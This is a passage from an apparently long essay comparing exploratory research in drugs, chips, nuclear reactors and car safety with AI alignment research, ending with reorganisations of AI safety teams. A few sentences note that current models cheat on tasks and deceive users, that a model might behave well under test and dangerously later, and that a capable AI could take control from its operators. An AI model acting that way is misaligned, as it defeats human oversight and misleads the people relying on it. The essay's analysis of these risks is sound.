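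The evidence counts against two innocent explanations for stopping these projects. A buyer might keep only the best of a start-up's drugs, but the result held for start-ups that had just one. A buyer might also want the people or the technology, but only 22 percent of the start-ups' inventors later worked for the buyer, and the abandoned molecules did not reappear in the buyer's later drugs. Purchases of overlapping projects were also unusually common just below the price at which companies must notify the antitrust authorities, and buyers closed down more of the projects bought just below that price.

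Cunningham and colleagues estimate that between 5.3 and 7.4 percent of acquisitions in their sample were killer acquisitions, or about 46 to 63 a year. Without killer acquisitions, companies would have kept developing a little over 4 percent more projects. But the chance of selling to a worried competitor may also encourage people to start drug companies, so the overall effect on society is unclear. Many biotechnology companies would struggle to find investors without the prospect of being acquired.

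### Cancer drugs that take too long

Lung cancer is the leading cause of cancer deaths in the United States. When Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) wrote *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, regulators had approved eight new lung cancer drugs in five years, all for patients at the most advanced stage, and had never approved one to prevent the disease. Budish and colleagues suspected that the length of trials was part of the reason. Regulators usually require evidence that a cancer drug extends patients' lives, and researchers have to wait much longer for that evidence when the patients would have lived for years anyway.

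Two prostate cancer trials reported in 2011 show how a trial's length affects the patent protection left when it ends. The trial in advanced cancer followed patients for a median of 12.8 months and took three years, while the one in early cancer followed them for a median of 9.1 years and took 18. A company typically files its patent when it discovers a drug, and the patent lasts 20 years. If the trial began as soon as the patent was filed, the drug would have 17 years of protection left after a three-year trial and two years after an 18-year trial. A private company paid for the trial in advanced cancer, and the National Cancer Institute, a government agency, paid for the one in early cancer.

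The same pattern appears across all registered cancer trials from 1973 to 2011. Cancers that had spread through the body, with a five-year survival rate of about 10 percent, had nearly 12,000 trials. Cancers that had not spread, with a survival rate of about 70 percent, had about 6,000. Only about 500 trials were for prevention.

Budish and colleagues tested whether early cancer gets less research simply because it is a harder scientific problem. They looked at cancers where regulators accept a quicker sign of success than survival, such as blood-cell counts in leukaemia. Among these cancers, longer survival was not associated with less research. They also compared public and private funders, who face the same science. Both funded fewer trials when results took longer, which is reasonable because everyone benefits from getting a treatment sooner, but the drop was significantly larger for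 private companies.

All six drugs that regulators had approved for preventing cancer fit this account, because their developers either used a quicker measure of success or relied on publicly funded trials. Budish and colleagues estimate that American patients diagnosed in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of slow trials. They cannot tell how much of the loss comes from the patent system and how much from impatient managers or investors. The result applies directly to AI companies if impatience explains most of it, but much less if patents do, because patents are less important in AI.

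Alignment has a similar measurement problem. Researchers want to know whether a method will still work on far more capable systems, and they may have to wait years to find out. Tests on current models, like blood-cell counts, give quick results and so attract research, but they help only if they predict how the method will perform on later systems. Agent foundations has no quick measure of success that most of the field accepts.

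### A shared plan for computer chips

In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. A decade later he revised this to every two years. The metal-oxide-semiconductor (MOS) transistor, a tiny switch that turns a current on or off, is about as clear a dominant design as any industry has had, and chipmakers kept up the pace for decades mostly by shrinking it.

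No company can develop a new generation of chips alone, because each generation needs new machines to print the circuits, new light-sensitive coatings and new testing equipment, all made by different suppliers. These suppliers have to coordinate their timing, since one that is ready two years early has no customers and one that is two years late delays everyone else. American chip makers, under pressure from Japanese competitors, therefore began to publish shared targets. In 1984 their research consortium, the Semiconductor Research Corporation, set goals for 1994. From 1992 the industry's trade association published a full roadmap, which became international in 1998.

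*Scaling Moore's Wall* (Khan, 2017), a history of these institutions, says the roadmap covered 15 years in five three-year generations and listed the technical values that each generation would require. Engineers could see which requirements had no known solution and how long they had to find one. Communications of the ACM notes that the roadmap set out tasks for academic researchers as well as for manufacturers and equipment suppliers. Companies could then invest in one part of the problem with some confidence that others were working on the rest.

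The roadmap extrapolated from existing trends and was sometimes badly wrong. The 2003 edition forecast that processor speeds would rise about 18-fold by 2018, to 53.2 gigahertz. Speeds levelled off almost immediately because faster chips used too much power, so companies put several slower processors on each chip instead.

The roadmap also drew researchers toward near-term problems. The Semiconductor Research Corporation reorganised its programmes to match the chapters of the 1994 edition, and academics cited the roadmap's problems when they applied for grants. Meanwhile, IBM, AT&T and Texas Instruments were cutting or redirecting their central laboratories, as part of a wider retreat from corporate science, and Intel had never had a central laboratory. A 1995 analysis for the industry found that companies and the government were spending too little on long-term research to solve the problems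 in the roadmap, and suggested that universities do more of it. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's agency for long-term research, was the main funder of alternatives to the standard transistor.

The steady progress in chip density became much more expensive. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and three other economists, estimates how many researchers chip companies' research spending would pay for by dividing it by the wages of skilled workers. By this measure, each doubling of chip density took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Progress per researcher therefore fell by almost 7 percent a year and halved about every ten years, which is close to the rate for drugs.

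### From public research to the factory

By the mid-1990s engineers could see a limit to the standard transistor. Its gate is an electrode that lies on top of a flat channel and switches the current in it. As the channel gets shorter, the gate loses control of the current, which leaks through even when the transistor is off. In the 1998 roadmap, the most ambitious target was a gate 35 nanometres long by 2014, and nobody knew how to meet any of the targets beyond 2002.

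In 1997 DARPA invited proposals for transistors smaller than 25 nanometres, beyond anything in the roadmap. The programme's head, Fabian Pease, wanted to know whether the next step would be an exotic device that used new physics. *The FinFET Breakthrough and Networks of Innovation in the Semiconductor Industry* (O'Reagan and Fleming, 2018) reports that all ten to twelve proposals were for smaller MOS transistors. The strongest came from Chenming Hu, Tsu-Jae King and Jeffrey Bokor, professors at the University of California, Berkeley. One of their two designs, which became known as the FinFET, turned the channel on its side to make a thin fin, so that the gate could wrap around it and control the current from several sides.

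Digh Hisamoto, a researcher at the Japanese company Hitachi, had published work on a similar device in 1990, and he joined the Berkeley team on leave soon after the proposal. At least 18 students, postdoctoral researchers and industry visitors also contributed. The team depended on equipment at Stanford and a nearby national laboratory that no single university could have afforded. Intel invited the team to present its work several times in the early 2000s. In 2012, 15 years after DARPA's call, Intel became the first company to sell processors with fin-shaped transistors.

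Public money paid for research that was too early for companies, but the result, the FinFET, was easy for them to use. It was still a silicon MOS transistor, and manufacturers could make it by adapting their existing methods. O'Reagan and Fleming call it a continuation and recombination of earlier technologies. Replacing silicon altogether would have required new factories, new equipment and newly trained engineers. Even in a programme meant for radical ideas, applicants submitted only proposals that suited the existing industry, perhaps because they knew its manufacturers would eventually have to adopt them.

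Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography took longer. Lithography uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon, and a shorter wavelength allows finer patterns. For years the best machines used light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, while EUV uses 13.5. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Researchers in Japan, at Bell Labs and at American national laboratories showed in the 1980s that EUV lithography might be possible.

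When the US government cut its support for EUV lithography research in the mid-1990s, Intel organised a group of chip companies that paid the national laboratories about $250 million to continue the work. ASML, a Dutch maker of lithography machines, later joined the group and took on most of the development. The work fell years behind schedule, and in 2012 Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC each bought part of ASML to speed up development. Factories began to use EUV for commercial chips around 2018 and 2019, more than three decades after the first experiments.

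At several points, extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography would have failed any test of short-term value. Its future customers kept the project going because they knew exactly what they needed the machine for and could find no cheaper way to stay on the industry's roadmap.

### After the roadmap

The roadmap's last edition appeared in 2016. The number of companies with leading-edge factories had fallen from 29 in 2001 to eight in 2015. Khan argues that this consolidation undermined shared research as well as competition. When many manufacturers and suppliers used the same technology, they all benefited from common research, and even IBM's long work on copper wiring for chips soon spread to its rivals. With only a few large companies left, each had more reason to pay for its own projects. The Semiconductor Research Corporation lost members and let the remaining ones earmark money for work they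 wanted. SEMATECH, a manufacturing consortium that industry and government founded in 1987, stopped being a separate organisation.

The customers also changed, as companies such as Google and Apple began designing specialised chips for their own use. These designs can bring large gains, but mainly to the company that owns them, whereas improvements to the basic transistor had helped everyone.

The search for a replacement for the silicon transistor had modest support throughout. In 2005 six American chip makers started the Nanoelectronics Research Initiative to find a new kind of switch by about 2020. The initiative and its public partners spent about $20 million a year. A related set of university centres later received about $50 million a year, though only some of them worked on replacements. By comparison, SEMATECH had spent about $200 million a year on improving manufacturing. Between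 2001 and 2013 the roadmap's chapter on future devices included more than 20 candidates, which editors added and removed as hopes for them rose and fell. None had replaced silicon by the time Khan finished the history in 2017.

The US government then became more involved. R&D World reported on a $216 million DARPA electronics initiative that included $75 million for work beyond traditional Moore's law scaling. In 2023 DARPA and the Semiconductor Research Corporation started a five-year programme with seven university centres. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside about $11 billion for chip research, far more than any earlier programme. But public funding on this scale can be withdrawn as suddenly as company funding. In August 2025 the Commerce Department took back $7.4 billion intended for the non-profit that was to run a new national research centre.

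The leading chips of 2026 still use silicon transistors. In the newest ones, the gate surrounds the channel, extending the FinFET's design. Exploration within the dominant design has continued well after the roadmap ended, but the search for more radical alternatives has not yet produced a product.

### Harder problems or less nerve

Output per dollar can fall because problems get harder or because companies avoid promising risks, and the ratio alone does not show which. Caution may even improve the ratio for a while. If 100 ordinary drug candidates produce 18 approvals, 100 candidates that are one standard deviation more novel produce about 14, according to figures from Krieger and colleagues. A company that switched to near-copies would look more productive at first, but later there would be fewer new drugs for others to build on.

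The better drug studies avoid this problem by comparing decisions about similar science. More cash led companies to choose more novel drugs, public funders supported slow trials that companies neglected, and an acquired project's chances of continuing depended on what its new owner already sold. All three findings show that companies leave worthwhile research undone. But the effects are small compared with a hundredfold fall in drugs per dollar. For example, ending killer acquisitions, in which a company buys a competing project to shut it down, would raise the number of continuing projects by about 4 percent. Harder problems, tougher competition from old drugs and stricter rules probably account for most of the decline.

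Chip makers paid for an 18-fold increase in research to keep Moore's law going, but they were much less willing to look for a replacement. The $20 million a year for the Nanoelectronics Research Initiative is less than a two-thousandth of the $46.7 billion that American chip companies spent on their own R&D in 2023. They may have been timid, or right to judge the candidates poor. No study of chips has a comparison as clean as the Medicare one, so it is unclear which. Progress per researcher may have fallen so far partly because almost everyone was working on the same kind of device.

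Alignment researchers face the same ambiguity when an unconventional agenda produces few results. More funding may help little if the agenda is simply difficult, but a modest amount of secure funding could help a lot if funders or companies have avoided the agenda because its results are slow or hard to judge.

### Who wanted the result

In both industries, exploratory research continued outside the largest companies' main research programmes, but one of those companies was usually ready to buy or use the results.

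| Research | Who paid at the early stage | Who would use or buy the result |
|---|---|---|
| New drugs from biotechnology firms | Private investors, after publicly funded science | Large drug companies |
| Drugs to prevent cancer | Largely public funders | Patients and insurers, but often too late for a patent to pay off |
| FinFET | DARPA | Intel and other chip makers |
| EUV lithography | National laboratories, then chip makers | Intel, Samsung and TSMC |
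| A replacement for the silicon transistor | Government and a few chip makers | Chip makers, if one proved better than silicon |

A buyer gives investors a reason to fund work that will not earn money for years, and gives researchers a clear idea of what would be useful. It may also supply equipment and expertise, as Hitachi did when it let Hisamoto go to Berkeley. But having a buyer is not enough. Any chip maker would want a much better switch than the silicon transistor, and researchers have not found one in two decades of searching.

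Some unconventional alignment agendas are closer than others to producing something AI companies would use. Singular learning theory and the Alignment Research Center's work on rare failures resemble the FinFET in that outsiders can do the early research and AI companies could add the results to their existing methods.

Agent foundations and Steven Byrnes's work on human social instincts have no obvious buyer among today's AI companies. The closest comparison is cancer prevention, where the benefits were large but came too slowly for private companies, and public funders paid for much of the work.

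## Safety research in nuclear power and car making

Drug and chip companies can sell the results of most of their research. Research on reactor and car safety is closer to alignment research, because much of its benefit goes to outsiders, such as people who live near a power station. The nuclear and car industries also settled on standard designs, so their records show what happened afterwards to safety work on those designs and on the alternatives.

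### From submarines to power stations

A nuclear reactor needs a coolant to carry away heat, and most types also need a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that the chain reaction continues. Light-water reactors use ordinary water for both. In the 1950s engineers were also developing reactors cooled by gas, heavy water, liquid metal and molten salt. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*, in the first years of civilian nuclear power gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate.

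The US Navy wanted a small, simple reactor for submarines, and Admiral Hyman Rickover's team built one cooled by pressurised water. It powered the *Nautilus*, launched in 1954. When President Eisenhower called for peaceful uses of nuclear power, adapting a naval design was the fastest way to build a power station. Rofer (2015), in *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?*, reports that the first American plant, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, was running less than four years after work began. In the mid-1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold about a dozen light-water plants at fixed prices and lost heavily on them. Their losses amounted to a private subsidy on top of the Navy's.

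Cowan (1990) uses this history in *Nuclear Power Reactors* to illustrate technological lock-in. If a technology improves as people use it, an early lead can grow until the technology dominates the market, even if a rival would have been better with the same development. Suppose the cost of a plant falls by 10 percent each time the number built doubles. The sixteenth plant of the leading design then costs 66 percent as much as its first. A rival that would be 20 percent cheaper at equal experience starts at 80 percent of that first plant's cost. Its fourth plant would cost about 65 percent, but the buyers of its first three would each pay more than for the established design.

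American reactors became more expensive to build from the late 1960s, so falling costs cannot fully explain the dominance of light-water reactors. Utilities, suppliers and regulators were also familiar with them. Cowan describes light water as considered inferior to other designs, but this is hard to prove because the other designs were never developed as much.

Safety had little to do with the choice of light-water reactors. Alvin Weinberg, who suggested pressurised water as a coolant in 1944 and later directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, recalled in his autobiography that engineers "almost never compared the intrinsic safety" of these reactors with that of competing designs (excerpted in Energy From Thorium's *Quotes from Alvin Weinberg’s autobiography*, 2022). They assumed they could make any reactor safe by adding equipment.

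### The molten-salt reactor at Oak Ridge

Oak Ridge's main alternative was a liquid-fueled reactor, which pumped uranium dissolved in hot fluoride salt through its core. The idea came from a military project to build a nuclear-powered aircraft, for which the laboratory ran a small molten-salt reactor for nine days in 1954. Two years later Weinberg persuaded the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear power, to pay for a civilian version.

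*The Molten Salt Reactor Adventure* (MacPherson, 1985) is an account of the programme by its first director. In 1959 a task force compared three liquid-fuel designs and judged molten salt the most likely to work, and the AEC dropped the other two. The Molten Salt Reactor Experiment started up in 1965. It ran at full power for most of a 15-month period, and engineers repaired it safely even though its fuel system was highly radioactive. It closed in December 1969 so that the laboratory could spend the money on other parts of the programme.

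In 1972, the Atomic Energy Commission listed the design's safety advantages in *An Evaluation of the Molten Salt Breeder Reactor*. The fuel was already liquid, so the core could not melt down in the usual sense. The salt stayed more than 1,000 degrees Fahrenheit below its boiling point, so the system worked at low pressure. The salt did not react quickly with air or water, and it held radioactive iodine and strontium in stable compounds.

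The same evaluation listed disadvantages. Intensely radioactive material would spread through the pumps, pipes and fuel-processing plant, and the tanks for drained fuel would need completely reliable cooling. The reactor also produced tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that passes through hot metal. The AEC concluded that nobody could yet fully compare the design's safety with that of other reactors, so its superiority was a reasonable hypothesis that nobody had tested at the scale of a power station.

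The case for cancelling the programme was serious. During the experiment, radiation had made the reactor's metal alloy brittle, and a product of fission had caused tiny cracks in it. The experimental reactor produced 8 megawatts of heat, while a commercial plant would produce about 2,250. The experiment had also not tested the continuous fuel processing needed for a breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it uses. The AEC had spent about $150 million on molten-salt technology, including the aircraft work, and estimated that a commercial breeder could require up to $2 billion more from the government.

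MacPherson replies that Oak Ridge found ways to control the tritium and the cracking after the AEC wrote its evaluation, and that nobody in government then reassessed the design. A group of 15 utilities and several industrial firms had concluded in 1971 that the technology justified a demonstration plant, though they could not predict its performance with confidence. MacPherson was obviously attached to the programme, and the AEC division that wrote the evaluation was also running a competing programme. Recent opinion is also divided. In *Government Sector Activities to Reduce Thermal-Spectrum Molten Salt Breeder Reactor Investment Risk*, Holcomb and Tano argue that later technical progress is a reason to reconsider the cancellation. In *Molten salt reactors were trouble in the 1960s*, Ramana (2022) argues that the reactors are still troublesome today.

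The competing programme was for a fast breeder reactor cooled by liquid sodium, which was also far from commercial use. By 1975 the government was due to spend about $400 million a year on it, compared with about $5 million a year on molten salt in 1972. Oak Ridge asked in 1972 for $350 million over 11 years to build a demonstration reactor. The AEC refused, ordered the work to stop in January 1973, and revived it a year later. The government ended it for good in 1976. A large exploratory project therefore crowded out a small one. Companies' commitments to existing designs gave them less reason to support molten salt, but incremental work on light water was not its direct competitor.

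Weinberg lost his position during the same dispute. Roberto and Nestor (2014), in *Alvin M. Weinberg*, write that he learned late in 1972 that he would be replaced. He was on leave for part of 1973, and his departure became official that December. By his own account, he had angered the AEC by promoting molten salt reactors and questioning the safety of existing reactors. Chet Holifield, the congressman who oversaw nuclear policy, told him that if he was worried about safety, "it may be time for you to leave nuclear energy".

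The AEC also neglected safety research on light-water reactors. According to Rofer, Milton Shaw, who ran its reactor division, moved money from this work to the fast breeder because naval reactors had run for years without serious problems. Rofer suggests that continued research might have prevented the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011. This is speculative, since operators' mistakes contributed heavily to the first and a tsunami caused the second. But Shaw's decision shows that a dominant design doesn't guarantee funding for research into its dangers.

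### Making the standard reactor safer

Public pressure and regulation brought the research back. In 1971, tests on a small, electrically heated model of a reactor core raised doubts about whether emergency cooling water would reach the fuel after a pipe broke. The Atomic Energy Commission held hearings on the problem in 1972 and 1973 and then set stricter requirements. Congress split the agency soon afterwards so that the same officials would no longer both promote and regulate nuclear power.

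The next advance depended on having many similar reactors. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, led by Norman Rasmussen, broke possible accidents into chains of component failures, such as a pump that stops and a valve that sticks, and combined their probabilities. The method relied on a growing body of operating data, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. Critics attacked the study's results, but engineers adopted its method to find the weak points in each plant.

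The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Comparing Nuclear Accident Risks with Those from Other Energy Sources* (2010) reports that the calculated frequency of a large radioactive release fell by a factor of 1,600 between the earliest commercial designs and those under construction in 2010. The figure compares the original designs, and operators have since improved many older plants. Some of the improvement is directly observable. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell by two-thirds between 1990 and 2007, and the average radiation dose to each reactor's workforce fell by more than 60 percent.

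The record of serious accidents is less reassuring. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* counts ten events with core damage in about 19,000 reactor-years up to the end of 2021, or one in 1,900. With so few events, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 1,000 to one in 4,000, and it has probably fallen over time. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2015) found that accidents were becoming rarer but more severe. With 388 reactors running, it estimated a 50 percent chance of an event at least as costly as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years.

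The lowest calculated risks are too low to confirm from operating experience. If a design has a one-in-ten-million chance of a large release each year, 450 such reactors would have to run for about 22,000 years to produce one such release on average. The calculations are most useful for comparing versions of a familiar design, and least reliable where engineers have overlooked a cause of failure.

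Passive safety systems made reactors less dependent on pumps and operators. In Westinghouse's AP1000, gravity, evaporation and the natural circulation of water can cool the reactor for three days without outside power or human action. American regulators first certified the design in 2006, and the first AP1000 began commercial operation in China in 2018. Because the AP1000 is a light-water reactor, its designers could use decades of data on fuel, materials and accidents.

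The industry resisted even this kind of improvement. After leaving Oak Ridge, Weinberg promoted reactors that could not melt down, but he found that the industry "was not about to embrace" a safer concept than the light-water reactors it already had. Arrow's replacement effect may explain part of this resistance, because a visibly safer reactor would have raised doubts about the ones companies had already sold.

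### The airbag

Car safety was technically simpler than nuclear safety, because an airbag fits into an ordinary car. John Hetrick, an American engineer, patented an airbag in 1953. The difficult part was detecting a crash and filling the bag within a few hundredths of a second. By the late 1960s suppliers had sensors and inflators that could do this, and in 1971 Ford built a test fleet of cars with airbags.

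General Motors put airbags in 1,000 Chevrolets in 1973. From 1974 to 1976 it offered them on large Buicks, Oldsmobiles and Cadillacs for roughly $200 to $300 extra. The company had prepared to make 100,000 a year but sold only about 10,000 in total. Critics said that it barely advertised the option and that dealers discouraged buyers, so the sales don't measure demand very well. But the low sales gave General Motors a commercial reason to stop, and it dropped airbags after the 1976 models.

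In 1969, the federal government proposed that cars should protect people who took no action themselves, either with airbags or with seat belts that fastened automatically. Airbags became compulsory almost three decades later.

| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1972 | Regulators required automatic protection in all new cars from August 1975, but later postponed the deadline |
| 1976 | The transportation secretary suspended the requirement and proposed a trial of up to 500,000 cars |
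| 1977 | A new secretary reinstated it, starting with large cars in the 1982 model year |
| 1981 | The Reagan administration cancelled it |
| 1983 | The Supreme Court ruled the cancellation unlawful |
| 1984 | A new rule phased in automatic protection from the 1987 model year |
| 1991 | Congress required front airbags in all new cars from September 1997 and light trucks a year later |

Insurers did much to preserve the rule. They pay for injuries, so they benefit from safer cars even when buyers show no interest in them. Allstate campaigned for airbags throughout the 1970s, and another insurer, State Farm, brought the case that reached the Supreme Court in 1983. The court wrote that the car industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag". It found that regulators had cancelled the whole rule because of a weakness in automatic belts, without considering whether to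 require airbags alone.

Regulation also created work for researchers. A rule that limits injuries in a crash requires a reliable way to measure them. General Motors developed the Hybrid III crash-test dummy in 1976, and regulators later adopted it. Since 1975 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has kept a record of every fatal crash on American public roads. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, began rating cars in its own frontal crash tests in 1995.

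Such tests also show how narrowly companies can respond to a measure. In 2012 the institute introduced a test in which only the outer edge of a car's front hits a barrier. The first 11 cars tested were all from luxury brands, and only three earned an acceptable or good rating. Some companies do explore safety without being forced to, however. Volvo made one of those three cars and had studied that kind of crash for years. It had also introduced the modern three-point seat belt in 1959, before any American rule required one.

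The first airbags in wide use inflated hard enough to protect an adult without a seat belt, which was too hard for a child or a small driver sitting close. They killed more than 290 people in low-speed American crashes between 1990 and 2008, although animal tests in the 1970s had already indicated the danger. In 1997 regulators let companies reduce the force, and they later required systems that adjust to the person in the seat. Most of the deaths occurred in cars built before these changes.

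NHTSA estimates that front airbags saved about 50,000 lives in the United States between 1987 and 2017, including about 2,800 in 2017. In the 1970s regulators expected automatic protection to save as many as 12,000 a year, but far more people now wear seat belts, which leaves fewer lives for airbags to save. Better roads, medical care and drink-driving laws also contributed to the fall in American road deaths, from 5.5 per 100 million miles driven in 1966 to 1.1 in 2019.

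The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that safety rules had saved no lives overall, because drivers with better protection took more risks. Later research on seat belts has generally found this effect to be much smaller. The long delay also hurt research, because each reversal of the rule made it riskier for a supplier to invest in airbags. A regulator that keeps changing its rules may therefore discourage the work it wants.

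### Measurable safety and costly alternatives

A settled design helps safety researchers because each result applies to many products. Engineers who find a faulty valve in one reactor can check hundreds of similar ones, and a crash test of one car predicts how thousands of others will protect their occupants. Better measurement then helps regulators write rules and insurers reward compliance. Evaluations of widely used kinds of AI model could improve in the same way.

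The same accumulated knowledge makes alternative designs harder to study. A molten-salt reactor needed different materials, fuel processing, repair methods and safety rules, and Oak Ridge could not answer the AEC's doubts without building a larger one. Rules written for the dominant design can add to the difficulty, because the developer of another design must first establish which ones apply. The airbag avoided most of these problems because carmakers could add it to the models they were already making.

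Such delays can last for decades. China started a 2-megawatt experimental molten-salt reactor in 2023, more than half a century after Oak Ridge shut down its own. Funding alternative designs can also waste money. Physics Today's *DOE’s advanced nuclear reactor program deemed ineffective* describes a review that criticised the US Department of Energy for spending $450 million on a fuel that most of the advanced reactors it funded could not use. Peter Lyons, a former head of the programme, replied that the fuel might suit other reactors, including some cooled by molten salt.

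Conventional alignment research resembles work on the airbag or the AP1000 reactor, and regulation could lead to more of it as the AI industry matures. Agent foundations is more like the molten-salt reactor programme, since rules about the safety of current models give companies little reason to fund it. Regulators could support agent foundations only by paying for it directly or by requiring evidence that current methods cannot provide.

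### Learning from accidents

Nuclear engineers and carmakers could learn from failures and try again. The accident at Three Mile Island led to better training and control rooms, and American utilities set up a joint body to inspect one another's plants. Car crashes are so common that researchers can measure the effect of a new device within a few years. Carmakers could correct even the airbag's fatal flaw, though it killed several hundred people.

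Some alignment researchers worry about a failure that nobody could correct, such as a highly capable AI system taking control from the people who run it. Regulators could not wait for a record of such failures before acting. A long period without one would also be weak evidence of safety if each new model could do things that earlier models could not. A long period without failure is better evidence for a power station, which may run for 40 years with much the same physics.

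Other researchers expect smaller failures to warn of catastrophic ones. Current models already make mistakes, cheat on tasks and sometimes deceive users, and developers can study these cases and adjust their methods. The disagreement is largely about whether small failures resemble catastrophic ones. Reactor engineers can estimate the chance of a rare accident from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody has a comparable list of parts for a neural network.

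Testing is also harder if the system can recognise a test. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in about 11 million diesel cars reduced emissions during official tests and let them rise on the road. People had written it deliberately, and investigators eventually caught it by measuring emissions in normal driving. An AI model might learn similar behaviour in training without any engineer intending it, and behave dangerously only when it is too late to intervene.

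The histories of reactors and cars support heavy investment in measuring and improving the dominant design if early failures give useful warnings. Otherwise, there is a stronger case for studying alternatives in advance, but choosing among them would be harder because researchers would lack the operating experience that Oak Ridge needed and never obtained.

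## What AI companies have done with exploratory research

Reactor makers and carmakers had settled on standard designs well before the disputes over molten salt and airbags. It is less clear that the AI industry has reached that stage. If it hasn't, something other than maturation probably caused the recent upheavals at AI companies.

### Is AI maturing?

The transformer is the best evidence that the AI industry is maturing. Sales of language models took off after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and nearly all the leading models since then have been transformers, so the design has probably just passed Anderson and Tushman's four-year test of dominance. Researchers are still altering the transformer. EconoTimes' *John Langford Says Microsoft AI Reorganization Clashed With His Research Priorities* (2026) describes a "full-bandwidth" version whose small test models matched or nearly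 matched standard transformers trained on about 50 percent more text. But Murmann and Frenken would expect such changes to continue after an industry had settled on the core of its product.

The product's purpose is much less settled. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), a Google DeepMind engineer attributes the company's later troubles to its priorities in 2025. Google concentrated on protecting its search business and beating OpenAI at chat, the engineer said, while rivals were developing agents, models that carry out long tasks such as writing software. Google's Gemini 3 had outperformed every rival in late 2025, but by August 2026 the company's strongest released model ranked behind those of at least five other developers. Utterback would call this uncertainty about the product's purpose target uncertainty, and he associates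 it with young industries.

Companies are also still entering the field. Microsoft, which long relied on OpenAI's models, is building its own, and the head of that effort told Foley (2026, *Microsoft 2.5*) that self-sufficiency is a long-term mission. Some companies have dropped out, such as the start-up Inflection, which lost its chief executive and several key researchers to Microsoft in March 2024. But the leading developers have not yet gone through a shakeout like the one in American car making in the 1920s.

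Spending on scale suggests that an industry is mature, because it makes entry more expensive. Google planned to spend $205 billion in 2026, according to a CNBC article excerpted in The Week's *Google* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, almost 12 times its annualized revenue for the third quarter of 2026. Obligations that large give a company a strong reason to prefer research with predictable returns, however old its industry is.

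Anthropic's revenue growth, however, suggests that the AI industry is not yet mature. The company took in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about 13 times as much as a year earlier, according to a CNBC report quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026). *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that growth slowed in that quarter and the company returned to an operating loss, but companies in mature industries do not normally grow thirteenfold in a year.

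The falling cost of AI is harder to interpret. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given test score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In Klepper's model, falling costs come from process research, which grows as firms grow. But Fortune (2026) reports that companies' AI bills have tripled even though the price of each unit of text has fallen, because agents that run for hours process much more text. Buyers are spending the savings on new uses, as one would expect while a product's market is still developing.

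On 19 November 2026 Anthropic became the first major AI lab to list on the stock market. It offered 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion, and ended the day with a market value of roughly $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Bernstein found that companies moved toward more conventional projects after listing. Anthropic's voting rules might weaken that effect, since its seven co-founders keep 50.1 percent of the votes on shareholder matters and a separate trust will appoint most of the board. It is far too early to see any effect on research.

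The AI industry of 2026 looks more like Utterback's transitional phase than his specific phase. The core technology is mostly settled, but its uses are changing and sales are growing very fast. Utterback expected firms in the transitional phase to increase their research budgets and take bigger technical risks. An AI company that narrows its research now therefore departs from the usual life cycle. Competition or the price of computing power is a more likely cause of the narrowing than the industry's age.

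### What can happen to a research group

A reorganisation can affect a company's research in at least three ways, though news reports tend to treat any reorganisation as the end of that research. The company may end the work, in which case everyone loses it. The researchers may take it to another division or employer, where it may do better or worse than before. Or the company may continue the work without publishing it, which keeps the knowledge in use but prevents outsiders from checking it or building on it. One group can also split, with some projects closing and others moving.

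### OpenAI's Superalignment team

The best-known case in alignment began in July 2023, when OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team, which aimed to solve the main technical problems within four years. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing Superalignment*, promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had already secured, to be used over those four years. This was a fixed amount, so if OpenAI's total computing power grew tenfold, the team's share would fall to 2 percent.

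The team did do exploratory work, including an experiment published in December 2023 whose result no product of the time depended on. Its researchers used a small, weak model to label training examples for the far stronger GPT-4, as a stand-in for people supervising a system smarter than they are. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically performed somewhere between the older models GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which was better than the small model but below GPT-4's full ability.

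Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Later that month Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune*, citing people familiar with the team, that it never received anything close to 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests. There were other problems too, as Sutskever had voted in November 2023 to remove chief executive Sam Altman, who returned within days.

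OpenAI ended the team, but much of the research continued elsewhere. Leike joined Anthropic the same month to lead work on similar problems. Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which said it would do nothing else until it had built its first product, a safe superintelligent system. The field did lose a large promised share of one company's computing power, but that promise had offered little protection because the company's managers still decided who got the chips.

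### Microsoft's AI Frontiers

Microsoft Research set up a laboratory called AI Frontiers in October 2023. John Langford, one of the organisers, explains why in *The End of AI Frontiers* (2026). He thought that after ChatGPT, a researcher working alone could no longer move fast enough, or build good enough systems for comparison, to convince anyone that a new idea was worth pursuing. Most of the laboratory's 50 or so people worked on agents, but several in New York wanted to develop new basic capabilities. Their work led to the full-bandwidth transformer. They were often badly short of computing power.

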